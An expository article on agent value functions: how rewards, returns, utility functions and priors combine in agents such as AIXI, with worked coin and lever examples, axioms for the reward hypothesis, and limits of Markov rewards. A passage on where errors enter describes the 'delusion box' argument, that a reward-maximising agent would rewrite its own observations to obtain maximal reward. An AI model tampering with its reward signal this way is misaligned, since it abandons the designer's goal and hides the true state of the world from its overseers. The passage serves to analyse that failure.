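# Utility, reward and the prior in an agent's value function

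## The basic setting of rewards, utility, value and priors

A value function gives a number to each way an agent could behave, so that the agent or its designer can rank the options. The number is a probability-weighted average of how good each course of events that might follow would be. An agent that does not know what kind of world it is in therefore needs a utility function, which scores each course of events, and a prior, which assigns a probability to each world it might be in. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the utility is usually the sum of those rewards.

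In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) trace the rule of maximising expected utility from Aristotle's ethics to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, who formalised it. The expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can be perfectly rational in this sense without being omniscient.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

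At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain why the reward is separate from the observation. An agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal, and explaining a goal in words requires an agent that already understands language. A signal that indicates only how good the present situation is avoids both problems, because the agent always pursues reward while the designer decides what earns it. People train animals with treats on the same principle.

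Their everyday example is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether none, one or both will show heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the current definitions. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts (a₁e₁a₂e₂…) so far. A policy, π, maps every history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one, but switch to two if the first toss shows two heads". An environment, ν, maps a history and the latest action to probabilities for the next percept. In the coin game, the environment consists of the coins, with whatever bias they have, and the payout rule. Genewein, Franklin and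 colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *From AGI to ASI* that an environment combines dynamics with a reward function. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in may therefore be unsure what earns reward as well as how the world behaves.

### Reward, return, utility and value

Suppose a player guesses "one head" three times in a row, and the coins show one head, then two, then one. Each step has its own reward, and here the rewards are 1, 0 and 1.

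The return adds up the rewards in a history, usually with discounts that make later rewards count for less. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 0.625. Kim and Lee's formula, which weights a reward k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, gives these discounts when the discount factor γ is 1/2. The weights add up to one over an endless run and to 0.875 over three rounds, which is the most a player can get in that time. Because of these discounts, a player who wins only the first round has a higher return (0.5) than one who loses the first and wins the next two (0.375). For tasks without an end, as Genewein and colleagues note, no trade-off between early and late reward is uniquely correct, so someone has to choose one.

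Utility is the more general notion, a function u that gives every complete history a number. If u is the return, the history above has utility 0.625. If the player cares only about winning most of the rounds, u might be 1 for any history with at least two wins and 0 for the others, and the same history has utility 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the return as one utility function among many. The meaning of "utility" varies somewhat across the literature. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, scores each partial history separately and applies the discounts afterwards, so for a reward-maximising agent the "utility" of a history is its latest reward. Wyeth and Hutter put the discounts inside u. For an agent that maximises discounted reward, the two conventions lead to the same sums.

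The value of a policy is its expected return. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, explains that an agent has to maximise the expected return because it cannot maximise the return directly. Before the coins fall, nobody knows which history will come about. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time. The value of always guessing one over three rounds is therefore half of 0.875, or 0.4375, so the player who collected 0.625 was somewhat lucky.

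### Averaging over environments

That calculation assumed the coins were fair. Suppose instead that the player considers two environments possible. In one, the coins are fair. In the other, each coin lands heads nine times in ten, so the probability of two heads is 0.81, of one head 0.18 and of none 0.01. The player gives the fair coins a weight of 0.8 and the biased coins a weight of 0.2. These weights are the prior, written w, which is the agent's degree of belief in each possible environment before it has any evidence.

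Utility and prior meet in one formula:

V(π) = Σ_ν w_ν Σ_h ν^π(h) u(h)

The inner sum gives the value of policy π in one environment ν. It multiplies the probability ν^π(h) that π and ν together produce a complete history h by u(h), which is how good that history is, then adds up the products over all histories. The outer sum multiplies this value by the environment's weight w_ν and adds up the results over all environments.

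For example, under the policy of always guessing one, fair coins produce the sequence one, two, one with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.0625, and the biased coins produce it with probability 0.18 × 0.81 × 0.18, about 0.026. The utility is 0.625 either way, so this history contributes 0.8 × 0.0625 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.026 × 0.625, or roughly 0.035, to the policy's value. Three tosses have 27 possible results when only the number of heads counts, and their contributions add up to a value of 0.382. The table compares this value with those of two other policies.

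| Policy over three rounds | Value, fair coins | Value, biased coins | Value under the prior (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess one | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.382 |
| Always guess two | 0.219 | 0.709 | 0.317 |
| Guess one, then two from there on if the first toss shows two heads | 0.414 | 0.349 | 0.401 |

The third policy is the best under the prior, though it comes first in neither environment. Compared with the best policy for fair coins, it does slightly worse if the coins are fair and much better if they are not. A player with the same utility function and the same two candidate environments, but equal prior weights, would rank "always guess two" first instead.

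The formula does not require a reward. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) applies it instead to a utility function over sequences of perceptions, and proves under certain assumptions that if the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The return does not have this problem when rewards are bounded and the discounts have a finite sum.

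Once percepts arrive, the agent replaces the prior with the posterior, which is the set of weights after the evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) multiply the old weight of ν by ν(h)/ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability of the history averaged over all environments with the prior weights. If the first toss shows two heads, the weight of the biased coins rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.81/0.362, about 0.45. A guess of two now wins with probability 0.50 and a guess of one with 0.36, which is why the table's third policy does better by switching. The rule is simpler for deterministic environments. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes it as eliminating every environment inconsistent with what has occurred and keeping the relative weights of the rest.

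### AIXI

Researchers have studied this structure most closely in an idealised agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises expected return, and its candidate environments are, roughly, all those that a computer program could simulate. Its prior conventionally gives an environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. No real machine can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that under the usual definition even a computation that can revise its answer forever is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, though it can be for a version that is allowed to fall slightly short of the optimum. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other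 agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though another agent may do better in any given environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent and adds that a badly chosen prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Not every agent of this kind needs a prior over environments. Kim and Lee construct one that predicts its own future returns directly, using a prior over rules for making that prediction.

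### The agent's prior and the designer's distribution

The weights w are part of the agent. A designer who wants to know how well the agent will do also needs probabilities over environments, and these can differ from the agent's. Russell and Subramanian use the designer's probabilities, given by a distribution p over environments. In their framework the utility function is "external to the agent and its environment" and defines the designer's problem. The value of an agent is the sum, over all environments E, of p(E) times the utility the agent brings about in E. This sum has the same form as the central formula, but the agent need not contain a utility function or any beliefs.

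Their example is an automated mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In one calculation, the sorter runs three decision rules in turn. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. With probability 0.5, only the first rule has finished by the deadline, and with probability 0.3, the first two have. The third never finishes in time. The expected quality is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. These probabilities describe only the designer's uncertainty, since the sorter does not itself assign probabilities to deadlines.

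In the coin game, the two distributions can easily differ. If the house knows that it uses biased coins, "always guess one" is worth 0.158 under the house's distribution and 0.382 under the player's prior. The player does badly despite making no mistake in reasoning.

The distinction also clarifies a dispute about simplicity. Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its value summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. These weights belong to the evaluator, and AIXI gets the highest possible score because it plans with the same weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind this definition. Genewein and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the framework, concede a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant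 measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. Both criticisms are stronger against simplicity weights as a standard of evaluation than as an agent's starting beliefs, because the agent revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, while the evaluator's weights stay fixed.

### Where errors can enter

An agent can maximise its value function perfectly and still not do what its designer wanted if the reward function, the signal that reports the reward, or the prior is wrong.

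A reward function is wrong when it differs from the goal it is meant to serve. Suppose the house runs the coin game to teach people to estimate a coin's bias, and pays for correct guesses. With the biased coins, a player who always guesses two collects most of the money without estimating the bias. The error is in u, and the agent will not discover it by playing more, because every payout follows the rule.

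The signal can be wrong even when the rule is right. A croupier may misread the coins, or the player may find a way to alter the display. Hibbard describes a formal version of the second case, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box". The box is a function that the agent sets as part of its action, and it rewrites each observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau argue, without a complete proof, that a reward-maximising agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because the rewritten signal gives the maximum reward at every step. The box would not raise a utility of the kind that Russell and Subramanian define in this way, because that utility scores the environment's actual states and the box changes only what the agent perceives of them.

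A wrong prior misdirects the agent through the weights w. A player who gives fair coins a weight of 0.8 needs one toss with two heads to change the guess. At a weight of 0.99 it takes four such tosses in a row, and at a weight of 1 no number of tosses is enough. At any weight below 1, evidence corrects the prior in this game, because the player sees both coins regardless of the guess. In many other environments, the agent sees only the results of what it tries. It may then explore too little, and the bias of its prior can persist indefinitely, as Leike and Hutter found for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors*.

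## Turning a reward signal into a utility function

### The return as a utility

For an agent that maximises reward, the utility in the central formula is the return,

u(h) = Σ γ_t r_t,

where h is an infinite history, r_t is the reward in its t-th percept and γ_t is the discount at step t. Wyeth and Hutter allow any non-negative discounts with a finite sum, and the halving discounts of the coin game are one choice.

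The return must be finite for every history, which requires both summable discounts and bounded rewards. Without discounts, a player who wins every round forever and a player who wins every second round both have infinite returns, so we cannot rank them by return. If the discount halves each round but the prize doubles, the return is still infinite. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and the discounts add up to Γ, every return lies between −RΓ and RΓ.

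The same conditions make the distant future unimportant. In the coin game, the discounts after round three add up to 1/8. A player who has won the first and third rounds has 0.625 so far, and the return of the endless game will be between 0.625 and 0.75 whatever happens next. After ten rounds, the uncertainty is less than a thousandth.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and adding a constant b turns the return into a·u(h) + bΓ. The second term is the same for every history, so it shifts the value of every policy equally and doesn't change their order. Suppose the house doubles the prize but charges a dollar a round to play. The three policies in the earlier table, worth 0.382, 0.317 and 0.401 under the prior, are now worth about −0.11, −0.24 and −0.07. The player now expects to lose money, but should still guess one first and switch to two if the first toss shows two heads.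 This holds only if the player cannot leave the game, since a charge per round favours policies that end it early. The added constant also matters when the agent's probabilities add up to less than one, which a later section covers.

### Writing a utility as rewards

The conversion also works in the other direction. Let u give a number to every finite history as well as every infinite one, write h_{1:t} for the first t steps of h, and define

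r_t = u(h_{1:t}) − u(h_{1:t−1}).

Each reward is the change in utility from the latest step, so the first n rewards sum to u(h_{1:n}) − u(ε), where ε is the empty history. If u is continuous, meaning that a long enough prefix of h determines u(h) to any desired precision, this sum tends to u(h) − u(ε) as n grows. The undiscounted sum of all the rewards then equals the utility up to an additive constant. The return is continuous in this sense because of the shrinking tail just described.

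The player from the first section cares only about winning at least two rounds of three. Let u be 0 until the second win and 1 from then on. A player who wins, loses and wins gets rewards of 0, 0 and 1. A win in round three earns 1 if the player already has exactly one win, and 0 if the player has none or two. The reward therefore depends on the whole history, not just the latest toss and guess.

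Many utility functions assign values only to complete histories, so the values of unfinished histories have to be defined separately. The LessWrong post *utility versus reward function partial equivalence* does this by fixing a policy π′ and defining the utility of an unfinished history as the expected utility of following π′ from there. The reward is again the change in utility from one step to the next. For an agent with a known, finite number of steps, the post proves that maximising these rewards leads to the same policies as maximising the original utility, whichever π′ is chosen. The proof covers only ideal reasoners, because the agent needs exact expected values.

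With endless histories and a fixed discount factor γ, the reward at step t also has to be divided by γᵗ to undo the discounting, which can make it grow without limit. Suppose each choice of action *a* at step t adds 0.9ᵗ to the utility, which is bounded by 9, and γ is 0.5. With "never choose *a*" as π′, choosing *a* at step t gives a reward of 1.8ᵗ, which is about 357 at step ten and has no upper bound. If the amount added to the utility falls like 1/t² instead, the reward is unbounded for every γ below one.

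The post also gives a case where the construction fails. The utility is 1 if the agent chooses *a* for ever and 0 if it ever chooses *b*, and π′ always chooses *b*. Every prefix then has an expected utility of 0, so all the rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer *a*. This utility is not continuous, since no finite number of *a*'s determines its value. But the failure also comes partly from the choice of π′. If π′ always chooses *a*, the undiscounted total starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the first *b*, which matches the utility. Continuity guarantees that the rewriting works for any π′, but some discontinuous utilities can also be rewritten with a suitable π′.

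### Received and computed rewards

The word "reward" means different things in the two conversions. In the first, it is a number the environment supplies as part of the percept. In the second, it is a number the agent computes from its history by a rule it already has. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) calls the goal "objective" in the first case, where an outside observer supplies the signal, and "subjective" in the second, where the agent can construct it from what it observes.

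The two agents are uncertain about different things. This is easy to miss because a received reward is also part of the history, so the return is a function of the history in both cases. A player who knows the payout rule can work out the winnings for any imagined sequence of tosses, so the prior only has to cover the coins. A player who only receives a dollar or nothing after each toss needs a prior that also gives weights to other rules that would have paid the same so far.

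A received reward can also give the agent information it cannot get any other way because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, the house could base its payouts on a camera the player cannot see. An agent that computes its own reward can use only its own observations and actions. Received and computed rewards also differ in how an agent might interfere with them, which a later section covers.

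### The reward hypothesis

Most reinforcement learning uses a narrower kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The probabilities for the environment's next state also depend only on these. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed what became known as the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. Whether this is true depends heavily on what can determine the signal.

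Bowling and colleagues set out to find exact conditions. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and begin with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
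- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This is a condition on gambles and differs from the continuity of u above.

These axioms hold exactly when the preference comes from the expected value of some utility function u, which is unique up to positive rescaling and a shift. If rewards may depend on the whole history, no further axiom is needed, because the change in u at each step can serve as the reward. Bowling and colleagues call this version trivial and note that the agent or observer would generally have to remember the whole history to compute such a reward.

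For a Markov reward they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two continuations A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in preference between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone. Their theorem says that all five axioms hold exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

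where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Here r is unique only up to positive rescaling. Adding a constant to every reward would change the goal, because the preferences also compare histories of different lengths and longer ones would collect the constant more often.

The player who wants to win two rounds of three violates the fifth axiom. After an opening win, one more win is better than none, so γ(win) cannot be zero. But one more win is as good as two, so the axiom requires those two continuations to be equally good in themselves, and therefore equally good after an opening loss. They are not, because after a loss the player must win both remaining rounds.

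Other axiomatic work has found the same structure with slightly different requirements. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that memoryless preferences, where a shared first step never reverses the ranking of what follows, lead to a reward per step and a multiplier on the future return. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger assumption. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives from seven axioms a discount that varies with the state and action and may exceed one, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. The fixed γ of most textbooks is therefore a restriction beyond the Markov one.

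Whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the axioms is a separate question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject two kinds of goals. Completeness excludes incomparable goals, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Continuity excludes incommensurable goals, where no amount of one good makes up for another. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as an example of things that may sometimes be incomparable. A designer who thinks they are must still decide how they compare before writing down a reward.

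### What Markov rewards leave out

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task that no Markov reward can express. An agent on a grid, whose state is its position, should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves at every position, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. The reward cannot make the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the best action in a state does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere.

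Failures of this kind are common. In small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and tested whether some Markov reward made exactly the policies in that set optimal. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed as the acceptable policies became less alike. The test runs in polynomial time and returns a suitable reward if one exists. One of their other counterexamples is weaker because it requires a reward that separates two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this goal, since both policies produce the same histories.

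*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of tasks and finds that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each. This result depends on what it means to express a task. If the reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, some Markov reward would work for any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, arguing that training rarely finds the best policy and the agent will end up with an imperfect one. This standard is demanding but seems right for a practical system.

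One class is risk aversion. A designer may prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such preferences with a concave function of the payoff, such as the square root, which gives the sure option 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, if the returns of two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, those returns differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's. A history-dependent reward can achieve this by giving √G − √G′ at each step, where G is the return so far and G′ is the return one step earlier. The first unit then earns 1 and the second only 0.41.

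Some tasks with several objectives cannot be captured even by a utility function over whole histories. Suppose the agent should maximise the smaller of two expected returns. One policy has expected returns of 1 and 0, the other of 0 and 1, and both score 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them has expected returns of 0.5 and 0.5, and scores 0.5. No utility function can reproduce this preference for the coin toss, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two policies' expected utilities and cannot exceed both. The preference violates independence, and giving the agent more memory does not help. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task is equivalent to maximising a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Bowling and colleagues construct cases where maximising one reward subject to a minimum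 on another also violates independence, as well as continuity.

Their third class is what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "You should always be able to return to the start state." Whether the agent can return depends on the environment's transition rule, and two environments can produce the same history even though only one of them allows a return. For any single known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can return and write a suitable reward. But no one reward works in every environment, unless the task only nominally depends on the transition rule. This is a serious limitation for an agent that does not yet know which environment it is in.

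Researchers can still train agents on such tasks. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for several multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal problems. These algorithms optimise something other than the expected sum of one Markov reward.

### Utilities without a reward signal

The agents in the AIXI literature use whole histories, so the Markov restriction does not apply to them. Several authors have gone further and dropped the reward signal.

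Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that AIXI can only optimise what it receives. An earlier proposal had replaced the sum of rewards with a utility over all actions and observations, but Mennen argues that this still covers only what the agent can see. AIXI predicts using a weighted sum over programs q that might be running the world. Mennen moves the rewards inside that sum and replaces them with U(q, y), a utility that depends on the program and the agent's actions y. Together, these determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. A utility of this form could express a preference for being able to return to earlier states, since q includes the transition rule. A later section discusses whether such utilities protect an agent from deceiving itself.

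Wyeth and Hutter describe Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents as exploring out of an intrinsic desire for surprise, and mention a "square" and a "Shannon" version. In information theory, Shannon's measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to what happened. With the prior of 0.8 and 0.2, the coin player gives two heads a probability of 0.362 and no heads 0.202, so the surprises are 1.47 and 2.31 bits. With equal prior weights they would be 0.92 and 2.94 bits. The utility of the same outcome therefore depends on the prior, so u is no longer separate from w. Surprise also differs from learning, because fair coins remain surprising long after the player has become certain that they are fair.

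Wyeth and Hutter define a general class in which u may be any continuous, non-negative function on finite and infinite histories, and the percepts need not contain rewards. They include finite histories because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. They say that this class covers the earlier proposals. Fitting Mennen's utility U into it takes an extra step, because U depends on the program and a history does not reveal which program produced it. Averaging U over all programs consistent with the complete history, using their prior weights, gives a function u that preserves every policy's expected utility. This u again depends on the prior, and it need not be continuous.

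### A utility with no best policy

Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because without it there may be no optimal policy. In their example, the agent can either wait or act at each step. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting. Acting at step 1 gives 0, at step 2 gives 0.5, and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step before acting is always better, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing. No policy is optimal, because policies can get arbitrarily close to a value of 1 without reaching it.

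Mennen had given essentially the same example in 2012 and worked out what an agent would do if it always chose the action that keeps the highest value within reach. At every step, acting would yield less than 1, while waiting would keep values arbitrarily close to 1 available. The agent therefore waits forever and ends up with 0.

The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because however long it has waited, the final utility may still be 0 or almost 1. Discounting removes the discontinuity. With a discount factor of 0.9, acting at step t has utility 0.9ᵗ(1 − 1/t), which is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5. The agent therefore does best to stop waiting and act at step 4.

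Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many actions and percepts. Some sequence of policies has values approaching the highest attainable level. Since each policy has only finitely many choices at any step, infinitely many of them agree on the first step, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy, and continuity ensures that its value is the highest attainable level. Wyeth and Hutter only sketch the proof for their general class. For a designer who rejects continuity, Mennen suggests choosing a policy within some tiny ε of the highest level at the start and never reconsidering it. In the example, committing to act at step 100 falls 0.01 short of that level.

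### Unbounded utilities and the tail of the prior

Utilities that can grow without limit cause a different problem, and here the prior is part of it. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that submits a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. He makes three assumptions:

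- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable function of its program's index gives a positive lower bound on that probability.
- The utility of the output is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions the expected utility of k does not converge, for any untried k.

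The proof compares how fast probabilities can fall with how fast utilities can rise. It defines B(j) as the largest output on input k among the first j programs in an ordered list of all programs, ignoring those that never finish. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, and it exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each j, de Blanc turns the program that achieves B(j) into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats the known results on the inputs the agent has tried, and on k it returns the first number whose utility is guaranteed to be at least B(j) in absolute value. Its probability has a computable lower bound, so one divided by that probability grows no faster than some computable function. B exceeds that function infinitely often, and each time probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely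 many terms at least this large and cannot converge.

The tail is so heavy because a program's output can grow much faster than its prior weight shrinks. If thirty extra bits turn a program that outputs 10^10 into one that outputs 10^(10^10), the weight falls by a factor of about a billion, while the output gains billions of digits. A slow-growing utility, such as the logarithm of the output, does not help, because the program can search for a larger output, and the instruction to search adds only a fixed amount to its length.

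De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to repeated interaction and utilities over sequences of perceptions. The argument requires the utility to be "computably unbounded", which means that for any number, a computation can find a finite opening sequence of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. If the utility is unbounded from above in this sense, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or +∞. If it is also unbounded from below, the expected utility is undefined. The agent can't rank its policies in either case.

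More experience does not solve the problem as long as the utility remains unbounded on the futures that are still possible. The troublesome hypotheses agree with everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability. AIXI can learn in any computable world because it gives every such world a positive weight, but this also means it never rules these hypotheses out.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, but it would then give up the claim to universality. Its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, although convergence would not be guaranteed. An uncomputable utility may also avoid the problem. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, the utility is unbounded but every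 policy still has a finite expected utility. De Blanc considers a bounded utility the simplest remedy.

Every utility in Wyeth and Hutter's class meets that condition, as the discounted return does, because it is continuous, and a continuous utility is bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts. If it were unbounded, then at every point at least one of the finitely many next steps would leave it unbounded. Following those steps forever would give an infinite history with no prefix that determines its utility even approximately, which contradicts continuity.

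## How the prior enters the value and a policy is chosen

With a bounded utility, every policy has a finite value in every environment. The agent uses its prior to combine these values and chooses the policy with the highest combined value. Consider a machine with two levers. Each pull of lever X gives a reward of 0.6, while each pull of lever Y gives 1 in environment B and 0 in environment A. The agent knows all of this except which environment it is in, and w is the weight its prior gives to B.

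### The mixture

The agent can merge its candidate environments into a single one, the mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which ξ gives no probabilities.

For the two levers, ξ gives probability w to a payment of 1 on the first pull of Y. It also gives probability w, not w², to payments on both of the first two pulls, because Y either always pays or never does. Conditioning ξ on the first payment therefore gives another payment probability w/w = 1, without a separate learning rule.

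In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) write the same process as a loop that updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each percept. If Y gives a reward, the weight of B rises to 1 and the weight of A falls to 0. Pulling X gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, so it never changes the weights.

AIXI gives each environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), which halves with every extra bit of program length. If A and B are the only candidates and B's program is k bits longer, then B's normalized weight w is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), which is 1/3 for one extra bit, 1/5 for two and 1/9 for three.

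A and B are the same machine with different reward rules, so the agent is uncertain only about the reward. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's prior gives exponentially more weight to simpler reward functions, just as it does to simpler dynamics. In a third environment, C, Y gives a reward of 1 for each of the first twenty pulls and nothing afterwards. C's program has to contain the number twenty, so C would normally start with less weight than B. The first twenty pulls of Y cannot change the ratio of their weights.

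If the prior includes the true environment μ, the mixture ξ eventually predicts almost as well as μ. The sum includes the term w_μ μ(h), so ξ(h) is at least w_μ μ(h) for every history h. The mixture's total surprise, −log₂ ξ(h), therefore exceeds that of μ by at most −log₂ w_μ bits, which is K(μ) for AIXI. This bound is the same for histories of any length, so the average excess per step falls to zero as the history grows. But the bound covers only the percepts the agent receives, so an agent that always pulls X predicts every payment correctly and never finds out what Y pays.

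### Value is linear in the weights

For a fixed policy π, planning in the mixture gives the same value as averaging over the environments:

V_ξ(π) = Σ_h ξ^π(h) u(h) = Σ_h Σ_ν w_ν ν^π(h) u(h)

= Σ_ν w_ν Σ_h ν^π(h) u(h) = Σ_ν w_ν V_ν(π)

The first line inserts the definition of ξ. The second changes the order of the sums, which a bounded utility allows.

Suppose the agent has two pulls and adds up its rewards without discounting. Always pulling X is worth 1.2 in both environments. Another policy is to try Y first, then stay with Y if it gives a reward and switch to X if it doesn't. This is worth 2 in B and 0.6 in A, so its value is 2w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 1.4w. The value of each policy plotted against w is a straight line, and these two lines cross at w = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

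The value of the best policy is not linear in w, because the best policy changes with w. At w = 0.5 the agent can get 1.3 in expectation. If it knew the environment in advance, it would get 2 in B and 1.2 in A, which averages 1.6. The difference of 0.3 is the most expected value it should give up for that knowledge.

### Why the agent explores

With one pull left, Y is worth w and X is worth 0.6, so the agent pulls Y if w exceeds 0.6. With n pulls left, trying Y first gives a total of n with probability w. Otherwise it gives nothing on the first pull and 0.6 on each of the others. This is better than always pulling X if

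wn + (1 − w) × 0.6(n − 1) > 0.6n,

which simplifies to w > 0.6/(0.4n + 0.6).

In an endless game with discount factor γ, the same formula holds with 1/(1 − γ) in place of n. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that geometric discounting can be interpreted as giving the agent a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. Such an agent can expect to live for 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is why that quantity replaces n.

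| Pulls left | Discount factor with the same threshold | Weight on B above which Y is worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.015 |

Suppose w is 0.2 and the agent has ten pulls. If it chooses Y first, it expects to lose 0.4 on that pull. But with probability 0.2 it will earn an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining nine, an expected gain of 0.72. The agent explores because it takes into account how it will use the result, even though the value function has no term for exploration.

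Trying Y risks the same loss of reward whenever the agent does it, while the possible gain grows with the number of pulls left. If Y is worth trying at all, the agent should therefore try it immediately. If the program for B is three bits longer than the one for A, B's weight of 1/9 is just below the threshold for ten pulls, so the agent never tries Y, even if it is in B.

Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. Suppose a third lever gives no reward and displays a random number. An agent given a bonus for surprising observations might pull this lever indefinitely, while one that maximises expected reward would leave it alone.

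### Alternating maximum and expectation

With more than a few steps, there are too many policies to compare one by one. The agent can instead work backwards from the end using the Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) [r + V*(hae)]

V*(h) is the highest value attainable after history h, r is the reward contained in e, and the value after the last step is zero. With discounting, each reward is also multiplied by its discount.

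With two pulls and w = 0.5, starting with Y is worth more than starting with X. If the agent pulls Y first and it pays, the last pull is worth 1. If Y fails, the agent switches to X and gets 0.6. Starting with Y is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3. If the agent pulls X first, its weight on B is still 0.5, so it pulls X again, for a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

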